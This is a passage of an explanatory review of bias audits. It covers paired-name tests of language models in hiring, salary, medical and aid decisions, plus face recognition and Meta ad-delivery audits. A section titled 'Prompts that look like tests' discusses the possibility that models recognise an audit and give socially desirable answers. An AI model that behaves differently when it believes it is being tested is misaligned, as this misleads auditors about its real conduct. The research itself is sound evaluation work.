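Gao and colleagues stayed as close to the study by Kline, Rose and Walters as they could. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, made four pairs of profiles for each, and asked 14 models to say yes or no to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs in which only the name differed. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose white names 2.12 points more often than Black names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 models released since then significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured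 Black names, two did so too weakly to survive a correction for the number of models, and four showed no reliable difference. The results for two model families illustrate the range:

| Model | Released | White call-back rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 points, not significant |
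| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | −0.16 points, not significant |

The results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with complete data favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to shape model behaviour after initial training first overcorrected the old bias and later came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their study includes only one model from before 2024. Tamkin and colleagues had already found in 2023 that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities.

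An average gap can also hide how often a name changes a decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two names different answers in 15% of pairs (3,643). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving the 3-point gap in the table.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of instability in résumé summaries, which a recruiter or another model may read in place of the résumé. They built 1,073 résumés from standard US job descriptions and matched them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes, and four models wrote 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences barely changed with the name, and the average tone was practically the same for every group. The fourth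 sentence occasionally changed a lot, mainly in summaries from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

To see whether this mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score the applicants' fit from 1 to 10. Average scores differed between the groups when the models read the full résumés, but the differences nearly vanished when they read only the fourth sentence. Individual applicants' scores, however, became less stable. With a pass mark of 6, Google's Gemma put the same application on opposite sides of the mark under two different names 10.2% of the time when it read only the fourth sentence, compared with 2.9% when it read the full résumé.

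Much of this instability has little to do with names. When a new name changed the fourth sentence by an unusually large amount, a second run under the same name also did so in 72% to 88% of cases. An applicant could fairly call such a decision arbitrary, but it is harder to call it discrimination because no group consistently loses.

When estimating salaries, by contrast, models gave women lower figures than men on average. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Average estimates were higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

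These versions differed in wording as well as in name. The men's profiles contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. Keita and colleagues ran a further experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models, in which they changed the wording and the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name line raised it in only four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the estimated effect of a male name line was −$329, with an interval from −$690 to $20. An employer could argue that "decisive" is relevant information about a candidate, so the headline figure overstates how much these models respond to sex alone.

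The effects of race were less consistent. When the models acted as recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The profiles also listed different affiliations for each group, such as professional society membership, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of race.

In medicine, Young and Matthews found almost no evidence that a patient's race or sex changed models' answers. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain and asked for a pain rating and a decision about opioids. The descriptions either labeled the patient's race and sex or signaled them only through a name. Young and Matthews compared seven other identities with a white man, and none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, they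 could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. They describe the study as exploratory and did not register its hypotheses and tests in advance.

The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the least certain comparison, the rates at which a model offered one could still differ between groups by up to 16 percentage points. Nine of the 17 configurations that handled these cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a disparity to appear. Six differences remained significant after a more lenient correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 points more often than to white men when it reasoned before answering (4.0 to 17.7). Human clinicians tend to err the other way, undertreating minority patients'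 pain. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had also treated groups differently on cases from the same collection.

The answers depended far more on the choice of model than on the imaginary patient's race or sex. The white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than repeating the identical question did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. An auditor who doesn't measure how often answers change when the same question is repeated could easily mistake ordinary randomness for bias.

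### Whether the result belongs to the model or the test

Earlier studies often disagreed even about the same model. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight audits from 2023 to 2025. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues found in a single 2024 study that models preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time.

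Lukk suspected that the question format explained the disagreement, and tested this with 600 requests for financial help, modelled on appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them. In the ratings, Black names scored 0.09 points higher than white names (0.05 to 0.14) and Asian names 0.05 points higher. In the rankings, Asian names came 0.067 places lower than white names (0.017 to 0.116), while Black names showed no effect. The direction changed only for some groups, and every effect was small. The cause of the applicant's hardship mattered much more. When the models divided the money, people whose hardship had an external cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it.

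Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting the data. For each field, they took 12 profiles without names and put the same 40 names on each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the applications in three formats: rating each one from 1 to 5, accepting or rejecting it, and ranking four side by side, with ties allowed. Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women with men. These four contrasts, across three fields and three formats, gave 36 planned comparisons, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

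Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names (0.002 to 0.092), about half of what Lukk had found. In the rankings, they came 0.03 places higher, but the interval (−0.15 to 0.20) was too wide to exclude a penalty as large as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 more sets of four applications. The combined estimate was 0.008 places (−0.044 to 0.060), which rules out a penalty of more than 0.052 places. Because they decided on this extension after seeing the first result, it is weaker evidence than the planned test. They did not extend the lending and triage tests, which could have missed a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, with a gap of −0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.2) between Black and white names.

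Part of the disagreement with Lukk may arise because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed their models to rank requests as tied. A model that has to put near-identical requests in strict order must separate them on some basis. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's requests through their five models and found effects in the same directions as Lukk's, but with intervals that included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on those particular requests.

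Vohra and Ravikiran found that one feature of the test itself, the order of the list, had a clear effect. The application listed first gained 0.11 places (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 in standardised units, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The difference between the two standardised figures was uncertain, so position mattered about as much as any demographic signal, and perhaps more. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first would mistake this advantage for an effect of race.

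Their study also shows how easily a balanced design can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points. The cause was their schedule, which had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### Wording, names and social class

Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings in hiring, and neither made a detectable difference when applications were balanced. Larger changes to a prompt can have large effects. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the employer. Black and female candidates then had interview rates up to 12 points higher, a much larger gap than Gao and colleagues found for race with their short, fixed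 prompt. In the salary experiment, telling the models to judge by the name alone, while still showing them the whole profile, widened the gap between men and women in eight of ten combinations.

A prompt can also conceal a disparity by supplying the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's pain rating in each case. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so their ratings could not have shown a racial difference. Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main experiment.

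The choice of names has a similar influence when a study uses only a few. In their six shorter cases, Young and Matthews used two names for white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. One small Google model rated the pain of the other seven identities 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, the model would have appeared to take white men's pain less seriously. Larger sets of names average out the effects of individual names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used three lists of 200 names with little overlap. Names for the same group changed the models' answers in almost the same way whichever list they came from (correlation about 0.99).

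A name can suggest a person's education, income or citizenship as well as race. If most of the Black names on a list also suggest a poorer family, the auditor can't separate the effect of race from the effect of class, however many names or pairs the experiment includes. The auditor could choose names that people associate with similar backgrounds, or state the candidate's background separately and see whether the gap persists. Otherwise the experiment measures the effect of a set of names, and attributing that effect to race requires further evidence.

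A name may also be too weak a signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. When the prompt said that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.3% of the time. When the only clue was a distinctively Black first name, it answered "Black" in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names. A name may affect a model's response even if the model doesn't guess the person's race, so these figures don't prove that the names had no effect. But a null result could occur because the model hardly registered the signal. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how their models perceived the names, which they acknowledge could explain part of their result.

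### Prompts that look like tests

When four applications are identical except for names that suggest four different races, the purpose of the test is obvious. Lukk compared these transparent prompts with disguised ones, in which the requests also differed in content. Lukk rotated the names evenly across the requests so that the effect of race could still be measured. The typical model divided the money equally every time with transparent prompts, but only 2% of the time with disguised prompts about race. The average gap between white and other names rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and random gaps grow when the requests differ.

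Lukk discusses several explanations for the equal splits. The models may have detected an audit and given the socially desirable answer, or they may have reacted to a format that resembles bias tests in their training data. Equal shares may also be correct when the requests differ only in a name. Prompts that varied the cause of the hardship were just as transparent but hardly ever led to equal splits, so transparency alone does not produce equal splits.

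Vohra and Ravikiran added a control that weakens the case that the models tied applications because they detected a test. In some rankings, the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these, as they did all the applications that differed only in a racial signal. Asked afterwards in an open question what the request was for, the models described both kinds of ranking as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Near-identical applications and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the ties. Either way, a ranking in which all the applications tie provides no estimate of bias.

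How often models seem to recognise a disguised test depends on how the researcher asks. When the possible answers included a fairness test, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings. But they also chose it for 74% of similar rankings that contained no demographic contrast, so the option itself must have prompted the answer. When asked an open question, they mentioned a fairness test for only 2% of the disguised rankings and for none of the applications they saw one at a time. Recognition is therefore less likely to have distorted the results of the experiments by Gao, Keita and Young and their colleagues, which all presented one candidate or patient at a time, although a model could recognise a test without saying so.

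### What a null result with names leaves open

A model that treats applicants with Black and white names alike may still treat Black applicants worse for other reasons, such as dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models for racial bias using names and dialect. In the first experiment, he inserted names into 211 short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each person. All 19 models judged people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. In the second, he gave the same models texts with the same content in standard American English and African American Vernacular English. All 19 judged the writer of the African American Vernacular English version hireable less often, by an average of 30.5 percentage points, and the difference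 was statistically significant for 14 of them.

An audit of names alone would have shown these models slightly favouring Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the form of bias that outsiders test most often and left less visible forms uncorrected. His data on names fit this idea. The models that rated people with Black names as more hireable also rated them as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. He did not examine how the developers trained the models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

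The dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of texts. Changing the dialect also alters the writing itself as well as the writer's apparent identity, so some of the penalty may be a reaction to informality. A comparison with equally informal writing by white speakers would help separate the effect of informality from that of apparent identity. Törnberg argues that African American Vernacular English follows its own consistent rules, so nothing in the language itself justifies a lower rating for professionalism or education. An employer might still defend requiring standard English as a business necessity for a particular job.

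Other research also finds a gap between how models respond to open and to indirect signals of race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named the group but made negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, often rate standard English above African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the format of the test matters for dialect bias too. That study measured the stereotypes that models associate with a text and leaves open how far these affect actual decisions.

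Tonneau and colleagues made the broadest comparison of racial signals, with 14.8 million prompts asking three models for advice on health, salaries and legal problems. They indicated that a user was Black or white through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the answers clearly favoured Black users with at least one signal and white users with at least one other. A study using only one signal would have found a different direction for the gap between Black and white users than the majority of signals 32.4% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, but an auditor who uses a single signal can't know whether another would have reversed the finding. Names usually produced gaps close to zero, and results for dialect most often differed from the majority.

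One of the three models, OLMo-2, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black. Yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models, raising or lowering the outcome by up to 8%, depending on the topic. It apparently reacted to features of the language without associating them with race. This looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment, and a test that changes only the name would miss it.

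### From a signal to a group

A well-run paired experiment shows that a specific signal changed one model's output under one prompt. To estimate how the model treats real applicants, an auditor also has to know what share of each group carries the signal, which the experiment doesn't measure. If 10% of Black applicants and 1% of white applicants wrote in a way that triggers the 30.5-point penalty in Törnberg's experiment, dialect would lower the selection rate of Black applicants relative to white ones by 0.305 × (0.10 − 0.01), or about 2.7 points. That would nearly cancel the 3.1-point advantage from names, even if every Black applicant had a distinctively Black name. If 30% of Black applicants wrote that way, dialect would lower their relative selection rate by 8.8 points, far more than the advantage from names.

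Real applicants also differ in ways that paired experiments deliberately hold constant. Keita and colleagues gave all twelve versions of a résumé the same education and work history, so their experiment could not detect a model that gives too much weight to prestigious schools or unbroken careers. Measuring disparate impact still requires a sample that reflects real applicants.

The product an employer or hospital uses can also differ from the experimental set-up. Vohra and Ravikiran detected no change when the models submitted their decisions through a software function instead of plain text. But in a small follow-up with two models, letting them reason before answering reduced the advantage of Black names in the hiring ratings from 0.075 points to 0.009, though the intervals overlapped. When Young and Matthews switched on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it offered opioids to patients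 9 to 13 points less often.

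## Outside tests of products in use: face recognition and advertising

An auditor who tests the product itself avoids some of the differences between an experiment and real use. Outsiders have repeatedly tested face analysis services and advertising platforms this way. Several companies sell face analysis to any software developer who pays, so an auditor can open an account and submit photographs. Advertising platforms sell space to anyone with a few dollars, so an auditor can buy adverts and see who receives them.

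### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested services that label the person in a photograph as male or female. In April and May 2017 they submitted photographs to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii. They used the services as any paying developer would, which lowered the legal risk of breaking the companies' terms.

The existing collections of test photographs were unbalanced. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one collection released by a US government agency, so a product could misclassify most of them and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments include many women. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale,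 and they classed the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of appearances.

The products mislabelled the following shares of each group:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
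| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 35% is very poor, since random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error of that figure is about 3 points, and chance can't explain the gap. Testing for sex and skin type separately would have hidden much of the gap. For example, Face++ made fewer errors on darker men than on lighter men, and nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women.

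Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, because the European portraits were generally of higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in lighting and pose and included people of both skin types. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women in this set and no one else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors on that group means little by itself. The comparison with some 190 darker men is much firmer. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour caused the errors. Facial shape, or styles of dress and hair rare in the training data, might also explain them.

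### The re-test and the effect of naming companies

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, submitted the same portraits again. They tested the three companies that the first audit had named and two that it had not, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference in error rates between each product's worst and best group:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
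|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, and error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The audit very likely contributed to the improvements, since they were concentrated in the group it had singled out.

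It is less certain whether public naming caused the difference. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They picked Microsoft and IBM for the first audit partly for their market share, and added Amazon to the second because it was promoting its software to police. Kairos is much smaller than Microsoft or IBM and may have had less money to spend on the problem. Its founder had publicly discussed the first audit, so knowing about the findings was evidently not enough for Kairos to close the gap by August.

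Buolamwini and Gebru also gave the named companies, but not the others, private notice of the results. In December 2017, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported the results, they sent those companies the paper without company names. IBM released its new version 66 days after that notice, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. IBM must have begun work before the publicity. Private notice with a publication date might therefore have worked as well as naming, and five companies are too few to separate the two effects.

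Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company, but the paper explained how to assemble them, and IBM built its own copy. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on that copy, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Raji and Buolamwini accept that companies may have tuned the new versions to this kind of portrait, and that the software might do worse on other faces.

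The companies later did more than fix their software. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police use until Congress passed a law. These announcements followed mass protests over racial justice in the United States, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

### NIST's continuing tests

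Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests recognition. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from US government databases. Many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

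The tests have continued since then. Developers send NIST finished software, and the agency runs it on photographs that it keeps secret. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), describes the tests as free, repeatable and open to developers worldwide.

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, so if the software gives higher scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another, the first group will have more false positives.

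According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. They can occur when dark skin is underexposed or when the camera hasn't been adjusted for a very tall or short person. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras would do little to reduce those differences. They may arise because a group was rare in the training data.

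To measure false positives in one-to-one matching, NIST compares photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 33,000 of these comparisons produces a match. Grother's presentation gives the example of a recent algorithm from the company Innovatrics. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a fifteenfold difference.

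A search through a database is harder, because each photograph has many chances to match the wrong person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with 858,098 search photographs and a database of about 350,000 people. NIST compares men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. Its examples include false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

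NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches occur within a group and every additional person adds the same chance of one, software that distinguished women in each group equally well would still produce 3.4 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for East European women. A threefold difference for East Asian women could therefore come entirely from the database. Correcting for group size in this way reduces the 200-fold difference to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold difference to about 50-fold.

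The software a customer has installed may perform worse than the version NIST tested. NIST calls the submissions prototypes and says that its tests are not a certification. The developer may sell a different version, or the customer may keep using an old one, which Grother lists as a risk. He illustrates this risk with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched easily but two from 2014 did not. Customers also choose their own threshold, database and cameras, and their staff may review the matches.

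### The UK police database

A test in the UK shows how much the threshold matters. Police there search the Police National Database for faces from CCTV, phones and social media about 25,000 times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the police were using. The latest version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and Cognitec told the site that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

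For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, provided photographs. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and without a threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was absent, so any match above the threshold was a false positive:

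| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

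The same software can look faultless or severely biased depending on the row. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, but the rate for white people is so low that its standard error is just as large, and the true ratio could be very different. The gap in percentage points is more reliable. For Black women, the standard error was 2.6 points, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%. The rate at the same threshold also differed by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

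The highest threshold, 0.90, eliminated false positives in the test, but a disparity between racial groups remained. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. A missed match may help a suspect and harm a victim, so it is not obvious which group the disparity disadvantages.

A false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly suggests, who could then become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so which groups are affected also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top suggestions and white men 4% if the police searched equally for all six groups. If searches were in proportion to arrests, Black women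 would make up 9% and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

Even so, the errors would fall disproportionately on Black women. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests and white men for 69%. Black women would receive nine times their share of the wrong suggestions, and white men less than half of theirs. Reweighting the searches reduces the number of Black women affected but does not make each search for a Black woman any less error-prone.

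The percentages in the table would not carry over directly to real searches. The national database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database, so the software has many more chances to make a false match at any given threshold. CCTV images are often of lower quality than the volunteers' portraits and selfies. Officers also review the software's suggestions, and the laboratory did not test how well they catch mistakes.

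UK police forces responded quite differently from Microsoft. They successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A supplier of face analysis gains from fewer errors, but a police force may value a long list of candidates even if many are wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only shortly before the Home Office published the test in December 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

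According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026. Whether a bias is statistically significant depends on the threshold and the size of the test. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory's 2023 test of NEC's live face recognition software showed a significant imbalance against Black people only at lower thresholds. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory considered the differences in false positives at a threshold of 0.85 too small to be statistically significant, although all the errors the table lists at that threshold fell on Asian and Black people. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so a small disparity could easily go undetected.

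### Paired adverts

An employer can ask a social network to show a job advert to both men and women and still reach mostly men. The advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an advert, and the platform selects among them. Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, hold an automated auction for each opportunity to show an advert. The platform multiplies the advertiser's bid by its estimate of how likely the user is to respond, then adds a score for the advert's quality. It normally also sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget.

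Researchers separate the platform's part from the advertiser's by buying adverts in pairs:

1. They draw up a list of people whose race and sex are on public record, such as registered voters in North Carolina, and upload it as the target audience.
2. Meta does not report the race of the people who receive an advert, so the researchers make location a stand-in for race. For example, they can include only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others.
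3. They buy two adverts with the same audience, budget, schedule and objective. The adverts differ in one respect, such as the job on offer.
4. They compare the share of each group among those who received each advert.

Both adverts run under the same conditions, including how much time women spend online that day and how much other advertisers bid to reach them. If one advert still reaches a much more female audience than the other, the cause is how the platform treats their content.

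Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that Facebook's delivery of adverts was skewed even when advertisers targeted a broad audience. An advert's content and budget both contributed. Content matters because the platform predicts which groups will find an advert relevant. Budget can matter, without anyone intending it, because some groups cost more to reach. If rivals bid heavily for women, an advertiser with little money will mostly win the auctions for men.

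Later audits addressed the legal question more directly. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran paired adverts for different jobs in 2021 and for different universities and colleges in 2024, and found skews that may violate anti-discrimination law. Such a claim requires the two opportunities to be comparable. A platform can attribute a skew between adverts for nurses and for lorry drivers to differences in who is qualified, but not if both jobs require the same qualifications.

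### Meta's remedy

In 2022 Meta settled allegations by the US Department of Justice that it had delivered housing adverts in a discriminatory way. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers the bids for an advert while it runs, to bring the audience closer to a target mix. "Variance" here is the settlement's own measure and differs from the statistical variance used for standard errors:

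- variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |target share − delivered share|

The target share is the group's share of all the adverts that Meta recently showed to people eligible to see the advert being measured. If men and women each have a target share of 50%, and an advert is shown 40% of the time to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal code.

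The settlement requires that, among housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% have a variance of at most 10% by sex and 81.0% have a variance of at most 10% by race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Every four months the firm receives summary figures from Meta and recalculates the results. It cannot inspect the underlying data and runs no adverts of its own, so it would struggle to notice if the figures were wrong.

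Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, identified ways to meet these targets without helping anyone. The measure counts showings instead of people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives every advert equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could exempt the largest ones from the race target and leave most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues say the settlement would allow this, but do not claim that Meta does it.

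They then tested the system itself. Meta applies it to any advert the buyer declares to be about housing, so they bought each advert twice, once with that declaration and once without. They could not leave a real housing advert undeclared without breaking Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20. They tested each of the six adverts for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs.

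The system reduced the racial skew. Without it, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs; with it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Skew by sex needed less correction, because variance was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system. These figures probably overstate somewhat how close the system came to Meta's target shares. Outsiders can't see those targets, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the adverts with the system switched on, and those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment is good evidence that the system made the audiences of very different adverts more alike, but weaker evidence that it brought them to the targets Meta had agreed to.

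Along with this improvement, the system reduced the number of people reached on the same budget by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups in the comparison saw less of the advert. Reducing a disparity in this way doesn't give anyone a better chance of seeing an opportunity. To stop the two adverts in a pair from bidding against each other, the test sent them to separate random audiences, so differences in competition may have affected the results for individual pairs.

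Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it seems to have much less effect. The audience for the hair product advert was 60–65% Black when no category was declared. It was 43–44% Black when the advert was declared as housing, but still 55–60% Black when it was declared as a job or credit advert. This comparison tested a single advert on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Variance stayed above 10% for both job and credit adverts, and Meta has no legally binding target for either.

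Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person. Splitting the budget doesn't guarantee equal audiences. Few advertisers know the race of the people they want to reach, but Meta already estimates race for its own system and could divide budgets for them.

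An earlier remedy had also fallen short in an outside test. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Meta agreed to change its targeting tools. Sapiezynski and colleagues later found demographic bias in the revised tools.

### What product tests reveal and miss

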